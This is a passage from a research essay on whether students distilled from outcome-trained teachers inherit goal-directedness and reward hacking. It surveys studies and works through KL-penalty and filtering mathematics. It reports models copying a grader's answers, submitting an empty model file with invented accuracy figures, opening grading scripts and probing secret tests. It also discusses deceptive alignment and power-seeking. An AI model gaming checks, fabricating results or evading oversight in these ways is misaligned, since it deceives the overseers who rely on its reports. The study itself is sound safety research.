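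A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does any system with respect to a goal that its actions can't affect. Easy goals provide less evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, the best policies scored lower for reaching it, because more policies would have done well anyway. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, but the researchers suggest that scores could be made negative for policies that do worse than chance.

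The score applies only to situations in which the observer watches the system, and it depends heavily on which goals the observer thinks to test. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little about the model, because any deterministic system looks perfectly directed at doing whatever it does. The score can also be as high for a habit that happens to succeed as for a deliberate effort.

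### Agency as adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition is meant to exclude habits that work only by luck. For example, a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow optimally, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

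They test this on another mouse, which stands on ice. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times out of four. An experimenter can change either probability, give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and see whether it behaves differently. If the ice usually sent it the wrong way, a mouse that wanted the cheese would deliberately set off to the left. To distinguish the goal from the means, the experimenter then stops the mouse's final position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse no longer cares where it ends up, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

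Whether outcome training produces an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stays fixed after training. They think the wider boundary is often the relevant one for detecting goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

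### A checker that changes

Neither definition was written with distillation in mind. The following case applies them to an invented example and is not a published result.

A teacher learned to solve maths problems under a checker that accepted only fractions, so it now writes 95 per cent of its answers as fractions and the rest as decimals. A developer records its solutions for students to copy, then changes the checker to accept only decimals. Before the change, the teacher and a student that copied it perfectly both have a MEG score of 0.49 for passing the checker. Their scores are the same, even though the checker rewarded only the teacher, because MEG depends on behaviour.

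The table compares four systems after the change. The score is MEG for passing the *new* checker, and a negative score means the system does worse than chance. Each system that adapts is assumed to produce decimals 95 per cent of the time.

| System | Answers after the change | Score for passing the new checker | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, retrained under the new checker | 95% decimals | +0.49 | Yes, through retraining |
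| Student with the old demonstrations | 95% fractions | −0.49 | No |
| Student with fresh demonstrations from the retrained teacher | 95% decimals | +0.49 | Yes, through the teacher |
| Student with the old demonstrations that notices the change while reasoning | 95% decimals | +0.49 | Yes, without retraining |

The student trained on the old demonstrations still scores 0.49 for passing the *old* checker. It is therefore as goal-directed as before under the behavioural definition, although passing that checker is no longer rewarded. Under the causal definition, it is not an agent with respect to the checker, even if we count its fine-tuning as part of the system, because repeating the fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would produce the same behaviour. We would have to include the teacher's original training in the system to find something that adapts.

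The student with fresh demonstrations does adapt, but to the consequences of its teacher's actions, not its own. Suppose the developer changes only the checker that the student's users apply. The teacher would keep producing fractions, and so would the student, no matter how many of its answers the users rejected. In practice a developer would probably use the same checker for both, which hides the difference.

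Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement in recommender systems. To stop such a system from manipulating its users, an earlier proposal had rewarded it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the clicks it actually got. But if developers fit that model to records of how people responded to past recommendations, a change in how people respond will change the model, and then the recommender, so outcomes regain their influence through the data. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive diagrams, the kind of analysis behind MONA's Theorem 3.1, are reliable only when the rules governing the rest of the diagram don't shift in this way.

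The student that notices the change is the hardest to classify. It might read an error message, or the checker's code, and work out that it should now write decimals, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed, and a language model can learn of a change in the same way. One could object that the student's policy hasn't changed, and that it was always following a general rule to write whatever the checker accepts. This makes little difference for safety, because a student with that rule would try to pass any checker it could understand, including ones its teacher never encountered.

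### Whether outcome training increases reward hacking

The ideal test of whether outcome training makes a teacher more of an agent, in either sense, would compare a model before and after outcome training, with nothing else changed. Published comparisons fall short of this, and most measure reward hacking, which is at best indirect evidence of agency.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks, such as searching logs and speeding up programs, in an environment where shortcuts were available. In one run, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It came across a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was asked to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never opened the model file, and handed in an empty model file along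 with invented accuracy figures.

R1-Zero exploited a shortcut in 13.9 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5), compared with 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 2.6) for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training was all reinforcement learning, while Thaman describes V3's as focused on fine-tuning. V3 is therefore not an earlier version of R1-Zero, and Thaman claims only an association. Part of the gap may come from good behaviour that V3 learned in fine-tuning.

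OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern, from 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 11.8 per cent for o3. Thaman also compares two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0), and describes the first as more reasoning-focused. This pair is less convincing because Sonnet 4.5 is the later model, and Anthropic may have dealt with the problem between releases.

A model's hacking rate also depends on its environment. Restricting access to the grader's files, along with other precautions, reduced the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without a significant loss of successful work. When Thaman made the honest solutions harder without changing the shortcuts, the rate rose for all 13 models.

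*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison because it follows the same models through several stages of training. The researchers trained models in an environment designed for studying reward hacking, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4 per cent in the original model to 41 per cent after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 per cent after fine-tuning to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that rewarding outcomes can strengthen a hack and spread it to new problems, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the developer has not deliberately made a hack available.

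Models without earlier outcome training are also getting scarce. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two small models from late 2024 because its researchers considered them the last generation before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became routine. A newer model's earlier training might mask the effect of further training or interact with it. Even a model with no reinforcement learning of its own, such as the released version of Qwen3-8B, may have been distilled from a model that had it.

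In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a subtler hack. They asked models to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether an answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could also pass by listing each train with its direction. Reasoning models trained with checkable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, systematically gave such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained that way, did not.

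A model can list the trains without knowing that a checker exists. Training may have reinforced lists because they passed, leaving a habit like that of the student with the old demonstrations. To show agency in the causal sense, an experiment would have to change what the checker rewards, or what the model thinks it rewards, and find that the model's behaviour changes to match.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

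Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI, using checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that its grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models respond, so a model could not get the behaviour by imitating them.

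Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. At a late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty did so 9 per cent of the time. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

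The documents give the grader and the developers opposing preferences because, if they mentioned only the grader, a model that tries to please its developers might guess that they shared the grader's taste. A model made a similar inference in an early trial. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

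This is the best evidence so far that outcome training increases agency in the causal sense. The rewards were the same for both copies, and only their beliefs about what would earn reward differed. The set-up resembles the student that notices a new checker, except that the researchers supplied the information through fine-tuning. But the earlier checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how sensitive the model was before any. Both sets of documents also made the earlier checkpoint break fewer promises than usual, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. When the researchers repeated the test with harmless coding-style choices, sensitivity to the grader rose on average across 14 evaluations, but the trend was stronger in some than in others.

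A second experiment compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. This fits the idea that learning to cheat makes a model attend more to its grader in general.

### Instrumental goals

If outcome training produces agents in a fuller sense, they might also show *instrumental convergence*: an agent with almost any aim has reason to avoid being switched off, gather resources and escape interference. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests for this tendency at 16 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, using checkpoints released by the model's developers.

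They used 76 scenarios. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks for its plans, including any steps that people might not notice. GPT-4o scored each response for signs of instrumental reasoning such as deception or evading shutdown. The share of responses that showed it changed as follows:

| Stage of training | Share of responses |
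|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between pairs of responses | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 (the peak) | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final rate was well below the starting rate. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent after fine-tuning to 22.4 per cent in the final version. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker for maths or code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or protect itself, and that training may concentrate the model's behaviour on the kinds of reasoning the checker rewards.

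The result counts against little more than a simple version of the premise, in which more outcome training always means more power-seeking. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 69 per cent of responses overall and only 55 per cent at the peak, so the height of the peak is especially uncertain. The scenarios test what a model writes, and the model may have become less likely to express power-seeking reasoning without becoming less disposed to it. Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which could have lowered the later scores if the model had learned to think longer before proposing anything.

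Helff and colleagues list Olmo3 among the models that gamed their checker. In their study, this family of models gamed the checker more than models without outcome training did, but in the other study it showed less instrumental reasoning after such training. Outcome training may make a model better at satisfying graders without giving it a goal of staying switched on.

### Cheating and looking for the grader

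Højmark and colleagues recount more striking behaviour reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up.

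Højmark and colleagues also report that both the early and the late o3 checkpoints sometimes looked for the program grading them, for example by opening a grading script. On tests designed to show whether a model targets its grader, the checkpoints did so in up to a third of attempts. Taken at face value, this behavior is closer to that of the student that reads the checker's code than to a fixed habit.

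Neither finding isolates outcome training as the cause. METR compared public models that differ in many ways besides their outcome training, and both o3 checkpoints had already had some reinforcement learning. More capable models can also find more exploits, regardless of what made them inclined to look.

### Agency without outcome training

Some people question the premise that agency comes from outcome training. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an essay on training models with curated data, points out that people pursue goals, and that a model trained to predict their writing learns to imitate this. For example, to continue a story about a burglar, a model has to produce sensible next moves for the burglar. The essay therefore regards such a model as already able to simulate many goal-directed characters with different aims.

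Both definitions can accommodate this. A model playing a careful accountant would be easy to predict from the accountant's goals. It might also adapt to a change in the tax rules if someone mentioned it, since an accountant would. The experiments are also consistent with this view. OLMo-3 gave instrumental responses to a quarter of the scenarios before its reinforcement learning, though it had already been fine-tuned. It would be safer to say that outcome training changes which goals a model pursues, and how persistently, than that it creates goal-directedness from nothing.

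According to the essay, reinforcement learning is still much more dangerous than imitation, because it involves a search for mistakes in the ratings. With imitation, if 1 per cent of the examples are bad, roughly 1 per cent of the model's behaviour should be bad, at least in familiar situations. But when the examples come from an outcome-trained teacher, that search has already happened during the teacher's training, and the examples may contain its results.

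## Imitating an outcome-trained demonstrator

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), Cohen and Hutter make a more careful case for the safety of imitation than the essay's point about bad examples. They argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. In 2022, they and Neel Nanda proved a related theorem that limits how far a cautious imitator can depart from its demonstrator. In distillation, the demonstrator is a model trained on outcomes rather than a person, which raises the question of how much of their argument still applies.

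### Why copying people might be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue that it would be very surprising if an advanced imitation learner took control of humanity and then let everyone die. They write, "No human has ever gained total control over humanity," and argue that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that behaved this way would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner is good at imitating. They conclude that anyone who claims otherwise should have to establish every step with care.

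One could object that nobody has had the chance to take total control, so history is weak evidence of what a person would do with that chance. The second half of the argument is a partial answer, because it also relies on what we know of human motives. An imitator of ordinary people may also be unable to take control.

The argument for imitating humans assumes that the demonstrator almost never does anything catastrophic and that the imitator closely resembles the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is instead a model trained on outcome rewards, the second assumption is no harder to satisfy, because a developer can generate as many of the model's solutions as the budget allows. The first assumption, however, loses its support. No outcome-trained model has taken control of humanity, but that record covers only a few years, and most of the systems could not have done so. We also cannot use our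 knowledge of human motives to predict what such a model would find acceptable.

For lesser harms, the evidence counts against the premise. R1-Zero exploited a shortcut in about 14 per cent of Thaman's cases, so a student that imitated it accurately would sometimes do so too.

Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to systems that imitate humans. They contrast these with long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning, which developers make as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They advise regulators to restrict these agents without burdening imitation learners. This advice is hard to apply to a distilled student. A rule based only on the training algorithm would exempt it as an imitation learner, even if it imitates the kind of agent they want to restrict.

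### Subroutines with goals of their own

Much of the article deals with a different worry, that something inside the imitator could take over its behaviour. The best-known version adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about *deceptive alignment*. A network trained to imitate people might develop a subroutine with its own goals. The subroutine would detect that it is in training and make the network imitate well, so that training leaves the subroutine unchanged and it can pursue its goals after deployment.

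Cohen and Hutter have two replies. The first is that training does not require the beliefs the subroutine would need. Training favours a subroutine only for helping to predict what a person does next, and the subroutine can do this without believing that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will alter it, or that deployment will follow. Modelling a world that ends with the current calculation is simpler.

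Their other reply is that the scheming would be useless. Some part of the network must predict the person, and during training the scheming part only approves that prediction, which requires no intelligence. Since training adjusts every parameter towards better prediction, it should tend to replace the scheming part with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built, and parameters that serve both parts complicate it.

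They answer two older arguments in a similar way. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a subroutine that directs the predictor's attention might seek power in order to predict better. They reply that the subroutine has no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the calculation. Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will eventually insert a harmful "prediction". They reply that it is simpler to suppose the data come directly from the world those beings would have chosen to broadcast.

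None of these replies depends on the demonstrator being human. If they are sound, they also make it unlikely that a distilled student will develop a scheming subroutine that its teacher lacked, because training would remove a subroutine that didn't improve the student's predictions. But they don't help if the teacher itself schemes. Reproducing the teacher's scheming would then improve the student's predictions, so training would strengthen the computation that does this.

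A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *formal inner alignment prospectus* illustrates this with "Dr Nefarious", who wants to manipulate people through their models. Someone asks a model to predict what he will do. The model fails at its task if it predicts him wrongly, but the better it predicts him, the more he can influence its users through it.

The replies to the remaining three arguments do rely on human demonstrators, at least in part:

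- David Krueger argued that "do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to fit its whole dataset, which is full of human limitations. They accept that this answer would fail if every recorded action were optimally planned, but doubt that anyone could build such a dataset, because people can't generally recognise optimal plans. Reward training followed by a filter is a step towards one, since a checker can select high-scoring behaviour that nobody understands. Today's teachers are far from optimal, so this weakens the answer without overturning it.
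- Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that takes itself to be in a story about an AI seizing power and continues the story. The answer is that human authors cannot write a plan for taking over the world that would work. This is a fact about human ability, and may not hold for a stronger teacher.
- Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human planning contains the ability to plan, and might use it to take control. Part of the answer is that it needs only the human kind of planning, which is rather lazy. The other part is that a plan inside a subroutine has no effect until something carries it out. But when the student imitates an agent, its outputs are commands that other software executes. If the teacher's recorded plan involves opening the grading script, a faithful student will open it too, without any rogue subroutine.

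### A theorem for cautious imitators

The theorem is from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The paper's imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. It updates the weights as it watches the demonstrator act, and uses only the models with enough weight, according to a threshold $\alpha$. It assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

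This caution protects the imitator against treacherous candidate models. Suppose one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly for a year and then predicts a terrible action. The true model gives that action a probability of 0, so the lowest probability is also 0, and the imitator asks for help. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the result, presents this as a way to limit what a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned subroutine that pursues a goal, could accomplish.

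In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent. At one point, its plausible models give one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so it uses the lowest, 0.11. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

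The theorem covers any bad event $B$ in the first $t$ steps. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true model, that model stays on the shortlist throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The chance that it does so and $B$ still happens is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_d(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_d(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}},$$

where $P_d(B)$ is the probability of $B$ if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, and $s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w+12)$ for $|A|$ available actions. As $P_d(B)$ goes to zero, so does the bound.

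The bound goes to zero extremely slowly. For a single choice between two actions, with $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $s$ is 960,000, and the bound stays above 1, where it is uninformative, until $P_d(B)$ falls below about $10^{-43}$. The theorem is therefore useful for showing that making something unlikely enough under the demonstrator also makes it unlikely under the imitator, but it doesn't provide a figure that a developer could rely on.

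The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be on the imitator's list of possible demonstrators, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The environment must respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it, and the demonstrator must remain available for questions. Ordinary distillation meets few of these conditions. It trains one network instead of keeping a list, and the network doesn't query its teacher when it is unsure.

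The proof doesn't require a human demonstrator. If a developer trains such an imitator on demonstrations from an outcome-trained model, the theorem still holds, but $P_d(B)$ is now the probability of the bad event $B$ under that model. Cohen and colleagues explain their interest in very unlikely events by observing that, "in a world largely governed by humans", we keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1 per cent. Someone would have to show separately that this is true of an outcome-trained demonstrator. If the bad event is exploiting a checker, $P_d(B)$ may be 10 per cent or more, which is too high for the bound to be reassuring. Asking for help when unsure also loses much of its value, because the imitator would be asking the same outcome-trained model.

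### What the student converges to

Under idealised assumptions, a student distilled from a reward-trained teacher is identical to the teacher, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which gives the objective

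$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The *KL divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. It can be read as the average evidence a sample from $p$ gives that it did not come from $q$. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the original model.

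Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the best policy under this objective as a Bayesian update. The original model is the prior, and the reward acts as evidence:

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the best policy, rearrange the formula to get $\log\pi_0 = \log\pi_T - r/\beta + \log Z$ and substitute that into the objective. The reward terms cancel, leaving

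$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi_T$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same expression for how far any other policy falls short. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for whole sequences of an agent's states.

The student now trains on samples from $\pi_T$. Fine-tuning minimises the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of minus the log probability that the student gives to the teacher's answers:

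$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[\log\pi_S(y\mid x)] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S).$$

The entropy $H(\pi_T)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are and doesn't depend on the student, so the minimum is at $\pi_S=\pi_T$. At that point the student has the policy that is optimal for the reward $r$, even though its training never used $r$ directly.

The student's probabilities even encode the reward. Solving the formula for $r$ gives

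$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given problem, so anyone with both models and $\beta$ could work out how much more the teacher's training rewarded one answer than another. The student's behaviour is what maximising the penalised reward would have produced, but this doesn't mean that the student represents the reward or wants it.

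On-policy distillation has the same ideal endpoint. It grades each token in the student's own text, and the expected total grade is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$, which is also highest when the two models match.

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for approximating it. They count reinforcement learning, filtering, and imitating a teacher that has already reached the target among the possible methods. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) includes a standard result about filtering. If one samples from the original model and keeps each answer with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the remaining answers are exact samples from $\pi_T$. A developer could therefore imitate an outcome-trained teacher without ever training one.

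This is a serious problem for applying the incentive claim to distilled students. The claim implies that their behaviour should differ from the demonstrator's, but in the ideal case it doesn't. The student can also learn multi-step hacks. If Farquhar and colleagues' ordinary model wrote ten trivial tests and then a program that passed them, a student trained on the full transcript would learn both steps, although it was never rewarded for writing the tests.

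### How well the penalty ties a teacher to people

The formula for $\pi_T$ includes $\pi_0$ because the penalty holds the teacher near the original model, which learned mostly from human writing. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* why this gives less protection, and less support for the human-source claim, than it might seem to.

Because $\pi_0$ only predicts people, a policy can be close to $\pi_0$ without being close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but $\pi_0$ gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the usual measure $\pi_0$ is still an excellent predictor, with $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\pi_0)$ of about 0.001. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence from $\pi_0$ of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward can outweigh, but its divergence from people is infinite.

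A graded reward can make the effect much larger. Suppose an honest solution earns 1 point and an exploit earns 2, $\beta = 0.05$, and the original model is a million times less likely to use the exploit than the honest solution. The extra point multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{1/0.05} = e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which raises them from one in a million to about 485 to one. The teacher therefore exploits in 99.8 per cent of its successful attempts. Switching to the exploit adds a penalty of only about $0.05 \ln 10^6 \approx 0.69$ points, less than the point it gains. A student that copies this teacher perfectly will do the same, even though no person ever used the exploit and the original model hardly ever did.

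Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation of human behaviour is "act like a person until some new event $E$ occurs, then maximise the reward $U$". As long as $E$ has never happened, this explanation has predicted everything as well as the truth has, and its program is only a little longer. The predictor must therefore keep some belief in it. The theorem says that, once $E$ occurs, some policy $\pi$ earns almost the highest possible reward while staying close to the predictor $\xi$. Up to a constant factor, its divergence satisfies

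$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \lesssim K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes its argument, $v$ is a score just below the maximum, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy acts. More human data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

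They looked for a milder form of this in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a tutor in a conversation, and an unmodified copy played the pupil. The tutor's reward was the positive sentiment of the pupil's replies. The tutor had a KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation instead of a fixed penalty. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral (0.5). The first few silences used most of the tutor's budget. After that, the original model assigned high probability to further silence, so the rest used almost none. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's tutoring as better in 88.7 per cent of comparisons.

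Even the smaller budget led to many empty replies. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would consist of a tutor repeatedly ignoring a pupil. The behaviour therefore seems much further from what people do than from what the model predicts they would do.

The experiment supports the central mechanism, in which reward training settles on a simple behaviour that the predictor had failed to rule out. But a silent tutor is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The theorem is also about an idealised predictor that nobody can build.

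The proposed remedy replaces the ordinary predictor with the cautious imitator from the 2022 theorem. Because this imitator uses the lowest probability among its plausible models, a policy that stays close to it is at least as close to the real demonstrator, provided the true model remains among them. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently. Using one to restrain a teacher would restore some support for the human-source claim, but using one to *imitate* an unrestrained teacher would not, because it would keep the student close to the wrong demonstrator.

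### Counting exploits in filtered data

Keeping only the teacher's solutions that pass a checker can increase the share of exploits. Suppose the teacher solves 20 per cent of tasks honestly, exploits the checker on 1 per cent and fails on the other 79 per cent. The honest solutions and the exploits all pass, so exploits rise from 1 per cent of the attempts to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, of the training data.

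Filtering is closely related to reward training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalised optimum for a pass-or-fail reward becomes the original model with its failures removed. The table applies the formula for $\pi_T$ to the example, with a reward of 1 for passing.

| | Honest passes | Exploits | Failures |
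|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Optimum with $\beta=1$ | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| Optimum with $\beta=0.25$ | 89.1% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Optimum as $\beta\to0$, or a filter | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |

The ratio of honest solutions to exploits is 20 to 1 in every row because the checker rewards them equally. Actual reward training may not preserve this ratio. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that developers commonly set $\beta$ to exactly zero. There is then no unique best policy, since a model that always exploits scores as well as one that is always honest. Kruszewski and colleagues add that nothing preserves the original mix of solutions without the penalty, and training tends to concentrate on a few of them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training early. The formula for $\pi_T$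 is therefore a rough guide to real teachers. The other half of the derivation still holds, because the ideal student copies whatever mix the teacher has.

Exploits make up a much larger share of what passes the filter when tasks are hard. If the model solves only 0.1 per cent of tasks honestly and still exploits 1 per cent, exploits are 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of what passes. This happens because the model produces very few honest solutions, even though the filter works as well as before.

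The share of exploits in the training data depends heavily on how the developer samples solutions. If the demonstrator attempts 1,000 of the easier tasks and 1,000 of the hard ones once each, the filter keeps about 210 solutions to the easier tasks and 11 to the hard ones. Of these 221 solutions, 20 are exploits, or 9 per cent. But a developer who wants the student to learn from hard tasks may keep sampling until every task has the same number of passing solutions. The exploit share is then the average of 4.8 per cent for the easier tasks and 91 per cent for the hard ones, which is about 48 per cent.

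*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this kind of filtering as among the most widely used and least documented methods in its area, and adds that developers can apply it at several points, even after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A single system may therefore go through more than one filter.

Repeated filtering favours whichever strategy passes most reliably. Return to the easier tasks, where the filtered data contain 4.8 per cent exploits, and train a student that copies these proportions exactly. On new tasks, suppose its honest attempts pass 80 per cent of the time and its exploits always pass. The developer filters the student's solutions, trains the next student on them, and continues in this way. Every round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest solutions by $1/0.8 = 1.25$, so after $n$ further rounds the exploit share is

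$$\frac{0.05\times1.25^n}{1+0.05\times1.25^n}.$$

| Further rounds | Exploits in the filtered data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 31.8% |
| 14 | 53.2% |
| 20 | 81.3% |

After ten rounds, exploits make up about 32 per cent of the data, although every student learned only by imitation. The procedure is in effect outcome optimisation. If a strategy passes with probability $p$, then $n$ rounds of filtering multiply its weight by $p^n = e^{n\log p}$. Penalised reinforcement learning with a reward of $\log p$ and $\beta = 1/n$ would apply the same factor, so more rounds have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

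How fast the exploit share grows depends on the gap in reliability between exploits and honest attempts. If honest attempts passed 99 per cent of the time, ten rounds would raise the share only from 4.8 to 5.2 per cent. The growth would also slow if students got better at honest work each round. A filter that judged the reasoning as well as the answer could change these proportions, depending on which exploits it caught.

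### Where real students depart from the calculation

In practice, a student trains on a finite sample of its teacher's behaviour, which gives some protection against the teacher's rarest behaviour but almost none against common behaviour. If one in a million of a teacher's kept solutions contained a particular exploit, a sample the size of DeepSeek's 600,000 would miss it about 55 per cent of the time. An exploit with a 4.8 per cent share would appear more than 28,000 times in a sample of that size.

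The student also copies imperfectly. On a long task, a small mistake can put it in a situation its teacher never encountered, where it is more likely to make another. Cohen and colleagues cite a bound from earlier work in which an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step in familiar situations can grow to as much as $T^2\varepsilon$ over a task of $T$ steps. With one error in 10,000 steps and a task of 50 steps, the bound is 0.25, compared with 0.005 if errors simply added up. One way to limit the problem is to train the student on its own attempts, as on-policy distillation does.

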